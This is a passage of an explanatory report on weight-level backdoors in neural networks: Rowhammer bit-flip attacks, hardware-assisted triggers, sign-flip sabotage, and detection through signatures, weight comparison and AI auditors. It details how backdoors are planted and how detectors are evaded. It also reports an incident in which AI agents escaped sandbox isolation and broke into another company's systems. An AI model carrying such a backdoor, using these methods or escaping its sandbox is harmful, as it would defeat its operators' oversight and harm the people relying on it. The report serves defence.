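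For example, suppose the weight is 0.75 and the neuron usually outputs 0.1. The flip changes the weight to 1.5, so on ordinary images the neuron's contribution to the attacker's class grows only from 0.075 to 0.15. The trigger raises the neuron's output to 10. If nothing else contributes to the attacker's class, its score on an image with the trigger is 7.5 before the flip and 15 after it. A correct class that scores 9 would therefore lose only after the flip.

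OneFlip succeeded in 99.6% of cases on average across four image datasets and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.06%. Li et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, report an average success rate of 98.9% for a one-bit attack on quantized networks.

The attacker must know the network's weights, run a program on the same computer and find a vulnerable memory cell that can hold the chosen bit. Li and colleagues flipped bits in two older types of memory, DDR3 and DDR4, and found 22,918 vulnerable cells on their two test machines. Some memory has a defence that refreshes the rows next to heavily used ones, but irregular access patterns can get around it.

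Earlier attacks needed more bit flips. Li and colleagues estimate that the attack in *TBT* (2019) needed about a hundred. *TBT* describes its attack as the first to plant such a backdoor after deployment. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reported the first complete attack of this kind on real hardware and found that earlier designs had assumed far more precise control over the flips than Rowhammer gives.

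An attacker can also flip bits outside the weights. In *Deep TROJ* (2024), the flip changes the record of where a block of weights is in memory, so the model reads a different block. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) attacks the program that runs the network, and needed an average of 1.4 flips on DDR4 memory. Both attacks could leave the original weights intact.

### Flips the attacker did not want

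OneFlip is designed to flip one bit, but hammering a row of memory often flips others too. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on three DDR4 memory modules from different manufacturers. The table shows the results for VGG-16, which classified 93.3% of ordinary images correctly before the attack.

| Memory module | OneFlip's success with trigger | Accuracy on ordinary images |
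|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Micron | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 70.1% | 66.7% |

An operator would probably notice such a loss of accuracy. The test may have somewhat understated OneFlip's performance, because Roy and colleagues gave every attack the same trigger size and position, while OneFlip normally generates its own trigger. Even so, the extra flips make the original 99.6% a poor guide to results on other memory.

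Their own attack, ROBBIN, uses the extra flips. It first maps which bits flip in the victim's memory module, then tries placing blocks of weights in different vulnerable locations. It keeps the placements whose combined flips strengthen the backdoor without lowering accuracy too much. ROBBIN's success rate was about 90% or higher on all three modules, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%.

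But part of that success came from the trigger, a patch covering about a tenth of the image. Before any weights were changed, the patch already produced the attacker's answer for 62% of images in a quantized ResNet-20 and 49% in the full-precision version. The flips on the Micron module raised these rates to 95% and 90%. ROBBIN also requires time to map the module and control over where the weights go in memory, so it best suits a service that runs for a long time on the same machine.

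Keeping weights out of the vulnerable locations removed the effect of the flips, but those locations made up 7.1% to 60.9% of memory, depending on the module. The attack is also hard to investigate, because an auditor who loads a fresh copy from disk tests a clean model.

### Destroying a model with two flips

An attacker who only wants to break a model doesn't have to preserve the model's ordinary answers, as a backdoor must, and needs neither a trigger nor examples. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, reverse the signs of the largest weights in a network's early layers.

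Their reasoning starts from how the network's error changes. Reversing a weight θ changes it by −2θ. In a trained network, where gradients are close to zero, the resulting increase in error is approximately

2θ²H

where H measures how sharply the error curves as that weight changes. If H is the same for two weights of 3 and 0.01, reversing the larger one does 90,000 times as much damage. Early layers are good targets because every later layer processes the mistake.

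Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking is a reasoning model that sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. Flipping the sign of one weight in each of two experts reduced its accuracy from 78% to 0%. The test had only 50 mathematics questions, but a fall from 39 correct answers to none is too large to be chance. The damaged model kept repeating "I'm going to help you with the solution". When 27 randomly chosen weights in the early layers had their signs flipped instead, the model still scored 70%.

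The same method needed more than two flips for the other two models, taking 14 to bring Qwen3-4B to zero and 32 for an 8-billion-weight Nemotron model. Flipping the first exponent bit was more destructive. One well-chosen flip was enough to bring each of the three models to zero, and a random one reduced the larger Qwen model to 6%.

Galil and colleagues assume that the attacker can already write to the stored weights. The possible routes they list include Rowhammer, malicious software with system-level access, compromised firmware and devices that can write directly to memory. Their results show how fragile the models are, but not how easily an attacker could make the two flips on a real server.

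### What error-correcting memory can fix

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to repair some faults. The simplest scheme keeps three copies of each bit and takes a majority vote. If one flip turns 000 into 010, the vote still gives 0, but if a second flip turns it into 110, the vote wrongly gives 1. Real memory uses more compact codes, which usually repair one flipped bit in each small group of bits.

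Such memory should correct OneFlip's single flip. It should also correct the two flips in Qwen if Rowhammer caused them, because the two weights are in different layers and therefore in different groups. Several flips in the same group can still get past the correction. Li and colleagues say that error correction makes Rowhammer harder but not impossible, and that most consumer computers lack it.

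Error-correcting memory does not stop a program from overwriting weights through ordinary writes. The memory calculates new check bits for each new value, so live trojans and subnet replacement still work.

A developer could instead give extra protection to the most important weights. When Galil and colleagues protected about 1% of the weights in ResNet-50, an older attack with up to ten flips reduced its accuracy by 1.3% rather than 93.9%. The protection worked much less well in MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, which still lost 44.3% of its accuracy.

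The Rowhammer tests of OneFlip and ROBBIN used image classifiers in the main memory of desktop computers. Large language models usually run on graphics processors with their own memory, so the success rates may not apply to them.

### HAMLOCK: half a backdoor in the chip

Even if the weights in memory are as intended, the chip may compute the wrong answer from them. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a network and a malicious chip. The attacker changes one neuron, or three in another version, so that it becomes unusually active when a small square appears in an image, but the network still gives the correct answer.

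The chip contains two added circuits. The first monitors the chosen neuron's output, and in some versions it reads only the exponent. An output of 0.5 has an exponent of 126 and an output of 8 has one of 130, so a circuit with a threshold of 128 can distinguish them without arithmetic on the full numbers. When the exponent crosses the threshold, the second circuit greatly increases the score for the attacker's class.

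With the malicious chip, the one-neuron version changed the model's answer for every image with the trigger in all four image collections. Without the chip, the model assigned at most 0.6% of these images to the attacker's class. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by no more than 2.6 percentage points. The three-neuron version succeeded in about 95% of cases, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*.

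Testing the model alone misses this backdoor. Scanners typically look for a pattern that makes a model give the wrong answer, and no such pattern exists until the model runs on the malicious chip. Two scanners found nothing, and neither fine-tuning nor removing inactive neurons stopped the attack. A test of the complete device could reveal the wrong answers, but only if the tester happened to use the trigger.

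The attacker must know the network's weights and either work at or have compromised a company that designs or makes the chip. If a customer sends such a company a clean network, the company can change the neurons itself. The customer can't easily compare the weights afterwards because they are inside the finished device. The attack targets custom chips for products such as cars and cameras, and Amgain and colleagues exclude ordinary processors and graphics processors.

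Amgain and colleagues estimated the circuits' size and power use with chip-design software. The circuits added at most about a tenth of a percent to the chip's area, but in one design the three-neuron version increased power use by a few percent, Help Net Security reports. The team argues that normal manufacturing variation would hide such differences, but they did not try hardware tests that look for malicious circuits. The evidence that HAMLOCK evades detection is therefore much stronger for the model than for the chip. Co-author Swarup Bhunia told Help Net Security that inspecting finished chips and monitoring a model's internal behaviour while it runs could together be an effective defence. He expects the method to extend to language models on custom chips, which his group is now studying.

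## Detecting a changed model and limiting the harm

Someone about to deploy a downloaded model can test its answers, verify its hash or signature, compare its weights with the original's, or inspect the weights without a reference copy. These checks require different information and miss different attacks.

| Check | What the checker needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
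| Ordinary evaluation | Test questions | How the model behaves on inputs like those in the test | What it does when a trigger appears |
| Hash or signature | The developer's hash or public key | That the files have not changed since the developer hashed or signed them | Whether they were clean at that point |
| Comparison with the original | A trusted copy of the original weights | Which weights differ, and by how much | Whether the change is harmful, and whether the original was clean |
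| Inspection without the original | Only the model | Whether the weights contain patterns typical of known attacks | Whether an unfamiliar attack is present |

None of them would expose HAMLOCK, which puts half of the backdoor in the chip.

### Why ordinary tests pass a changed model

In one of Microsoft's examples, the trigger is the arrival of 2027. A tester in November 2026 could ask the model a million questions and get normal answers to all of them, unless the tester changed the date given to the model.

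Ordinary tests can catch a backdoor that sometimes acts without its trigger. In one setting, the edited Nemotron model's backdoor acted without its trigger in 0.14% of tasks. At that rate, the chance of it happening at least once in 500 tasks is 1 − 0.9986⁵⁰⁰, or about 50%. To notice it, the tester would have to read the model's commands as well as the final scores.

The choice of test text also matters. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive language model planted backdoors in three small models from a plain-English description in 16.5 minutes for $1.74. Routine benchmarks did not reveal them. Edits made for Yelp reviews, which are mostly about businesses, seemed precise on similar text, but on IMDb film reviews they took effect without the trigger in an extra 8.75% to 10.50% of cases.

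The paper therefore recommends testing on varied text, trying approximate versions of likely triggers, and reporting errors separately for each class. Suppose a test has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and an edit makes the model misclassify 40 more of the negative ones. Overall accuracy falls by four percentage points, but accuracy on negative reviews falls by eight.

### What a signature shows

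A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. If one weight in a checkpoint changes, so does the hash. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can, in practice, find a second change that restores the original hash. A simple total of the weights lacks this protection, because an attacker who added 3 to one weight could subtract 3 from another and leave the total unchanged.

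A hash on the same web page as the model offers little protection, since an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A developer can instead sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for a different file.

In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced free software for signing models of any format and size, which they developed at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) with leaders from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a user verifies a model by giving its location, its signature, the expected signer's identity and the service that vouches for that identity. The system also records signing events in a public log called Rekor, according to Red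 Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

The current specification, OpenSSF Model Signing, covers collections of files, so one signature can protect the chat template and model code along with the weights. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer says that Google's Kaggle is also adopting the specification. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* in September 2025.

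But a valid signature does not show that a model was clean when it was signed. If an employee edits seven neurons the day before release, the company will sign a model with a backdoor in it. The people behind the GGUF campaign could also have signed their files, and verification would have shown only that the files came from them. A user therefore has to check who signed the model as well as whether the signature is valid.

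Several parties may also make authorised changes to a model in turn. A signed record can link each version to the one before it. Zeng and colleagues point to two existing ways of doing this: the OWASP Foundation's AIBOM, and C2PA, a standard that began with images and other media. Sharif has proposed a longer chain, from the training data to each answer the model gives, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force but not adopted as a standard. Sharif notes that two common formats for listing software components, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record a model's ancestry but give no cryptographic proof of it.

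### Comparing the weights with the original

Comparing a model with a clean earlier copy can reveal changes made before the model was signed. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft's security team recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model, the model it was made from, before deployment and after each update.

The result depends on what the checker measures. Suppose fine-tuning changes each of a layer's 12,000 neurons by 0.01, and an implant changes seven of them by 3 each.

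| Change | Neurons changed | Mean change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Implant | 7 | 0.00175 | 3 |

The implant's mean change is 7 × 3 / 12,000 = 0.00175, so a checker who looked only at means would conclude that fine-tuning had changed the model almost six times as much. But the implant's largest change is 300 times that of fine-tuning. Even if ordinary fine-tuning were added and raised the mean to about 0.012, which looks normal, the largest change would still be about 3 and would reveal the implant.

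One of the backdoored models in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a version of Microsoft's small Phi-2 model, differs little from the original overall but has one very large local difference.

Some of the backdoors in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* change a single neuron, while others spread the change across many weights. Searching for the largest change is better suited to the single-neuron backdoors. When the change is spread out, comparing the model with the original would still show that the weights had changed, but the edit would be harder to tell from fine-tuning.

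A detector can also make the opposite mistake and flag an authorised edit as an implant. Astra's repair of Qwen reversed one direction in 64 columns of two layers and left the rest of the model unchanged. A program that looks for large changes in a few places can't distinguish this repair from sabotage, because the weights don't show why they were changed.

*Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. The word means that someone has removed the direction in the model's internal vectors that leads it to refuse requests. All of these models differ from their originals, so a difference alone can't show which of them, if any, also has a backdoor.

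If whoever changed the model publishes the code that computed the edit, a reviewer can run that code on the original model and compare the result with the published file. Any difference is an undeclared change. The reviewer still has to test whether the declared change does harm.

### Looking for a backdoor without the original

Many users can't get the original weights, or don't trust them. Zeng and colleagues tested whether they could detect the backdoor in a Lazarus model from its weights alone, without the originals for comparison. They used 114 edited checkpoints of the same three models and 103 unedited public checkpoints.

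Their detector looks at the size of the weights around each neuron in the last MLP. In these models a neuron has two rows of incoming weights, g and u, whose results it combines by multiplication, and one column of outgoing weights, d. For an internal vector h, the neuron's activation can be at most ‖g‖ ‖u‖ ‖h‖², where the bars stand for length. If one neuron has to add a vector of length γ to the residual stream, then

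‖g‖ ‖u‖ ‖d‖ ≥ γ / ‖h‖²

Suppose the backdoor needs a push of length 600 and h has length 10. The product on the left must be at least 600/100 = 6. If no ordinary neuron has a product above 4, a threshold of 4 separates the two. An attacker could divide the push among three neurons, and then the formula requires a product of only 2 from each, which is below the threshold. (The formula sets a minimum, so it does not prove that a real attacker could get that low.)

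The detector that Zeng and colleagues tested combines five related measurements instead of using this exact threshold. Two came from studying how language models had spotted the edits, and one of these checks whether a neuron ranks near the top or bottom of its layer on all three lengths. The other three come from the design of the attack, one of which checks whether the outgoing weights point strongly towards a single token.

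The researchers fitted the detector on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and three of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). On their own, the two measurements inspired by language models flagged just as many edited checkpoints, but also ten clean ones.

A false-positive rate of 9.7% is high for a repository where backdoors are rare. If ten of 10,000 models had a backdoor, the detector would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 967 clean models, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. The test was also fairly easy, because the edited checkpoints used for fitting and testing came from the same three models and the same attack method.

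### Language models as auditors

Zeng and colleagues also gave each of the 217 checkpoints to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The auditors could examine the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but they had neither the original model nor any information about the attack. The table shows how many checkpoints received each verdict.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Edited | Clean | No decision |
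|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors were nearly always right when they called a checkpoint edited, but they were not much help in confirming that a checkpoint was clean. Astra never called a checkpoint clean. Claude did so 143 times, and in 47 of those cases, about a third, the checkpoint had a backdoor.

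In an earlier trial that looked more impressive, Claude Opus 5 found all seven changed neurons in a Nemotron checkpoint and recovered part of the hidden command, but its instructions included an example that named one of those neurons. The trial therefore doesn't show that Claude could have found the location by itself. In a separate session on the clean checkpoint, Claude misinterpreted a common pattern in which attention layers focus heavily on one position.

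Other researchers have had better results with different models and attacks. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), a language model examined vision-language models (which process both images and text) without running them. It flagged every model with a backdoor and none of the clean ones. In one case, it found weights that pushed the output towards the word "Safe" and away from "Unsafe". The researchers attribute this success to the edits being local, so it may not extend to edits spread over the whole network.

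*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks low-rank adapters. It calculates five statistics for each of four kinds of attention matrix and passes the resulting 20 numbers to a simple classifier that labels the adapter as harmful or not. The classifier made no mistakes on test adapters for three families of language models. An adapter is easier to check than a complete model because it contains only the change to the weights, separate from the original weights.

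*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* presents a scanner that labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label did not help distinguish the fifth backdoored model from the clean ones. The researchers used these 22 models while developing the scanner. They recommend it for deciding which models to investigate, not for approving models as clean.

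Microsoft's scanner from February 2026 found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News. The scanner looks for traces of poisoned training, so it might miss Lazarus.

### The objection about missing figures

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (10 November 2026) recommends using the most capable AI agents to audit weights. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam objected in ITPro that the article gave no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits does not show that an auditor would catch an edit that an attacker designed to evade detection.

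The Lazarus paper gives the detection and false-positive rates reported above, but they come from an experiment in which about half the checkpoints had a backdoor, not from a real repository. The account of the audits gives a time limit of two hours per session but no price. At that limit, auditing 10,000 models would take up to 20,000 hours of an agent's time.

The paper does not test an attacker who tries to avoid detection, and it leaves detection of other kinds of edit to future work. Khilar (2026) ran such a test on a different detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Khilar's method is meant to identify the trigger from the weight changes made by fine-tuning, without running the model. It recovered an exact trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Khilar then trained new backdoors with a penalty for scoring high on the detector's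 measurement. The method recovered neither of the two triggers, though the backdoors still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change.

The trigger remained in the weights. In all eight models trained with the penalty, it still ranked first at some of the places the method examined, though no longer at the one with the highest score. A better detector might therefore find it, but a new penalty might then defeat that detector too. Kirkwood's concern about attackers who adapt is well founded, although Khilar's backdoors came from fine-tuning and nobody has shown the same for Lazarus.

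Even in theory, no scanner can detect backdoors in every possible network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in certain networks so that even someone with all the weights and unlimited computing power can barely distinguish these networks from honestly trained ones. The proof requires that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences, and that the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the trainer's secret can efficiently find inputs that work as well as the trainer's. The proof does not cover edits to finished transformers.

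Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author of the Lazarus paper, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. The paper's results are consistent with this. Its detector, tested without the originals, misses three edited checkpoints in 35 and flags nearly a tenth of clean ones, so it is useful for screening but not reliable enough to approve a model.

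### Removing a suspected backdoor

The safest response to a suspicious model is to go back to a trusted copy. Someone without one might try to switch the backdoor off. Harabor and colleagues tried this by adding a steering vector to the activations of 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. A vector based on an existing method for detecting backdoors worked no better than random vectors. One based on the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. Steering also damaged the models' written answers, and multiple-choice tests did not detect all of the damage.

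Another approach is to prune the model by deleting neurons or weights that seem to do little. Dormant neurons are obvious candidates, but Zeng and colleagues point out that this does not prove a particular pruning rule would remove Lazarus. The backdoor in Phi-2 still produced its exact target after light pruning, at a setting of 1%.

### From developer to user

Suppose a developer trains a language model and uploads it to a repository. Someone else downloads it, quantizes it to run on smaller computers and uploads the new version. A hospital then uses that version as an agent to maintain its software.

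Nobody outside the developer's company can check what happens to a model between the end of training and signing. The developer should hash the checkpoint as soon as training ends, limit who can write to it, and compare the release version with the saved checkpoint before signing. This would catch edits to the finished weights by an employee or intruder, but not poisoned training data, so the developer also needs to test for hidden triggers.

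The repository can verify the signature when the files arrive and scan them for malware. Microsoft offers malware scans for prominent models on Foundry, its platform for AI models, and treats this as separate from looking for harmful behaviour in the weights. According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), the company is also working on automatic weight analysis and signatures for Foundry. Zeng and colleagues recommend that repositories display a model's provenance and audit status before download. Repositories have to repeat the checks for every update, because attackers can add harmful content after the first upload, as they did with the chat template in the GGUF campaign.

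**The modifier.** Anyone who modifies a model, for example by quantizing it, should first verify the developer's signature, because the new version could otherwise inherit someone else's tampering. The developer's signature will not match the quantized files, so the modifier has to sign them and state which model they came from and which software made the change. The repository or a later user can then quantize the original with the same software and compare the results. Someone also needs to test the quantized version itself, since some attacks appear only after quantization.

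As the user, the hospital should check that the signature belongs to the modifier it expected and ask for the declared base model, the list of changes and any audit evidence. A large number of downloads is not evidence of safety. The hospital should then test the exact files it plans to use, with its own agent software, in an isolated environment. Encryption protects the files only during transfer, so the hospital would need another check to detect a later change on its own server. That check has to include the copy in memory to detect the live attacks that leave the file intact.

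### Restricting what an agent can do

All of these checks can fail, so the operator should also limit what the agent can do. Suppose the hospital's agent has a Lazarus backdoor and, after a routine error message, issues a command to download and run a script that steals passwords. Zeng and colleagues note that OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two popular agent programs, give the model access to commands, the network and stored credentials by default. With those defaults, the attacker would have roughly the same access as someone logged in as the user.

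Restricted permissions limit what the script can access. An agent that fixes software tests needs the project's files and the testing program, but not patient records or the password for the live server. If the agent's account can't read that password, a script running under the same account can't read it either.

A sandbox is an isolated environment with its own copy of the files. If the script deletes everything inside it, the operator can discard the sandbox and start a new one. This protection fails if the operator puts real credentials in the sandbox or copies its output into the live system without checking it. Sandboxes can also have weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues mention that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past isolation controls during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

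Limiting the agent's network access could stop this attack at the first step. If the agent may contact only the hospital's code server and one software library, it can't download the script from the attacker's site. The same rule would make it harder to send stolen data out. However, the attacker could put the script on a permitted site or write a command that needs no network, such as one that deletes files.

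Requiring human approval lets someone read a command before it runs. Microsoft recommends it for high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. An agent that works mainly in a terminal could need hundreds of approvals a day, and people who approve that many harmless commands may stop reading them. An operator can reduce the number by letting the agent run harmless commands in the sandbox and requiring approval only for actions that would affect something outside it. Logs of commands, file changes and network connections help the operator find out what happened.

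These restrictions limit only a model's actions, but some backdoors cause harm through an ordinary answer. A classifier can label a malicious PDF as safe without access to a terminal or the network. The operator's best protection in that case is a second check that does not depend on the same model, such as a conventional malware scanner.
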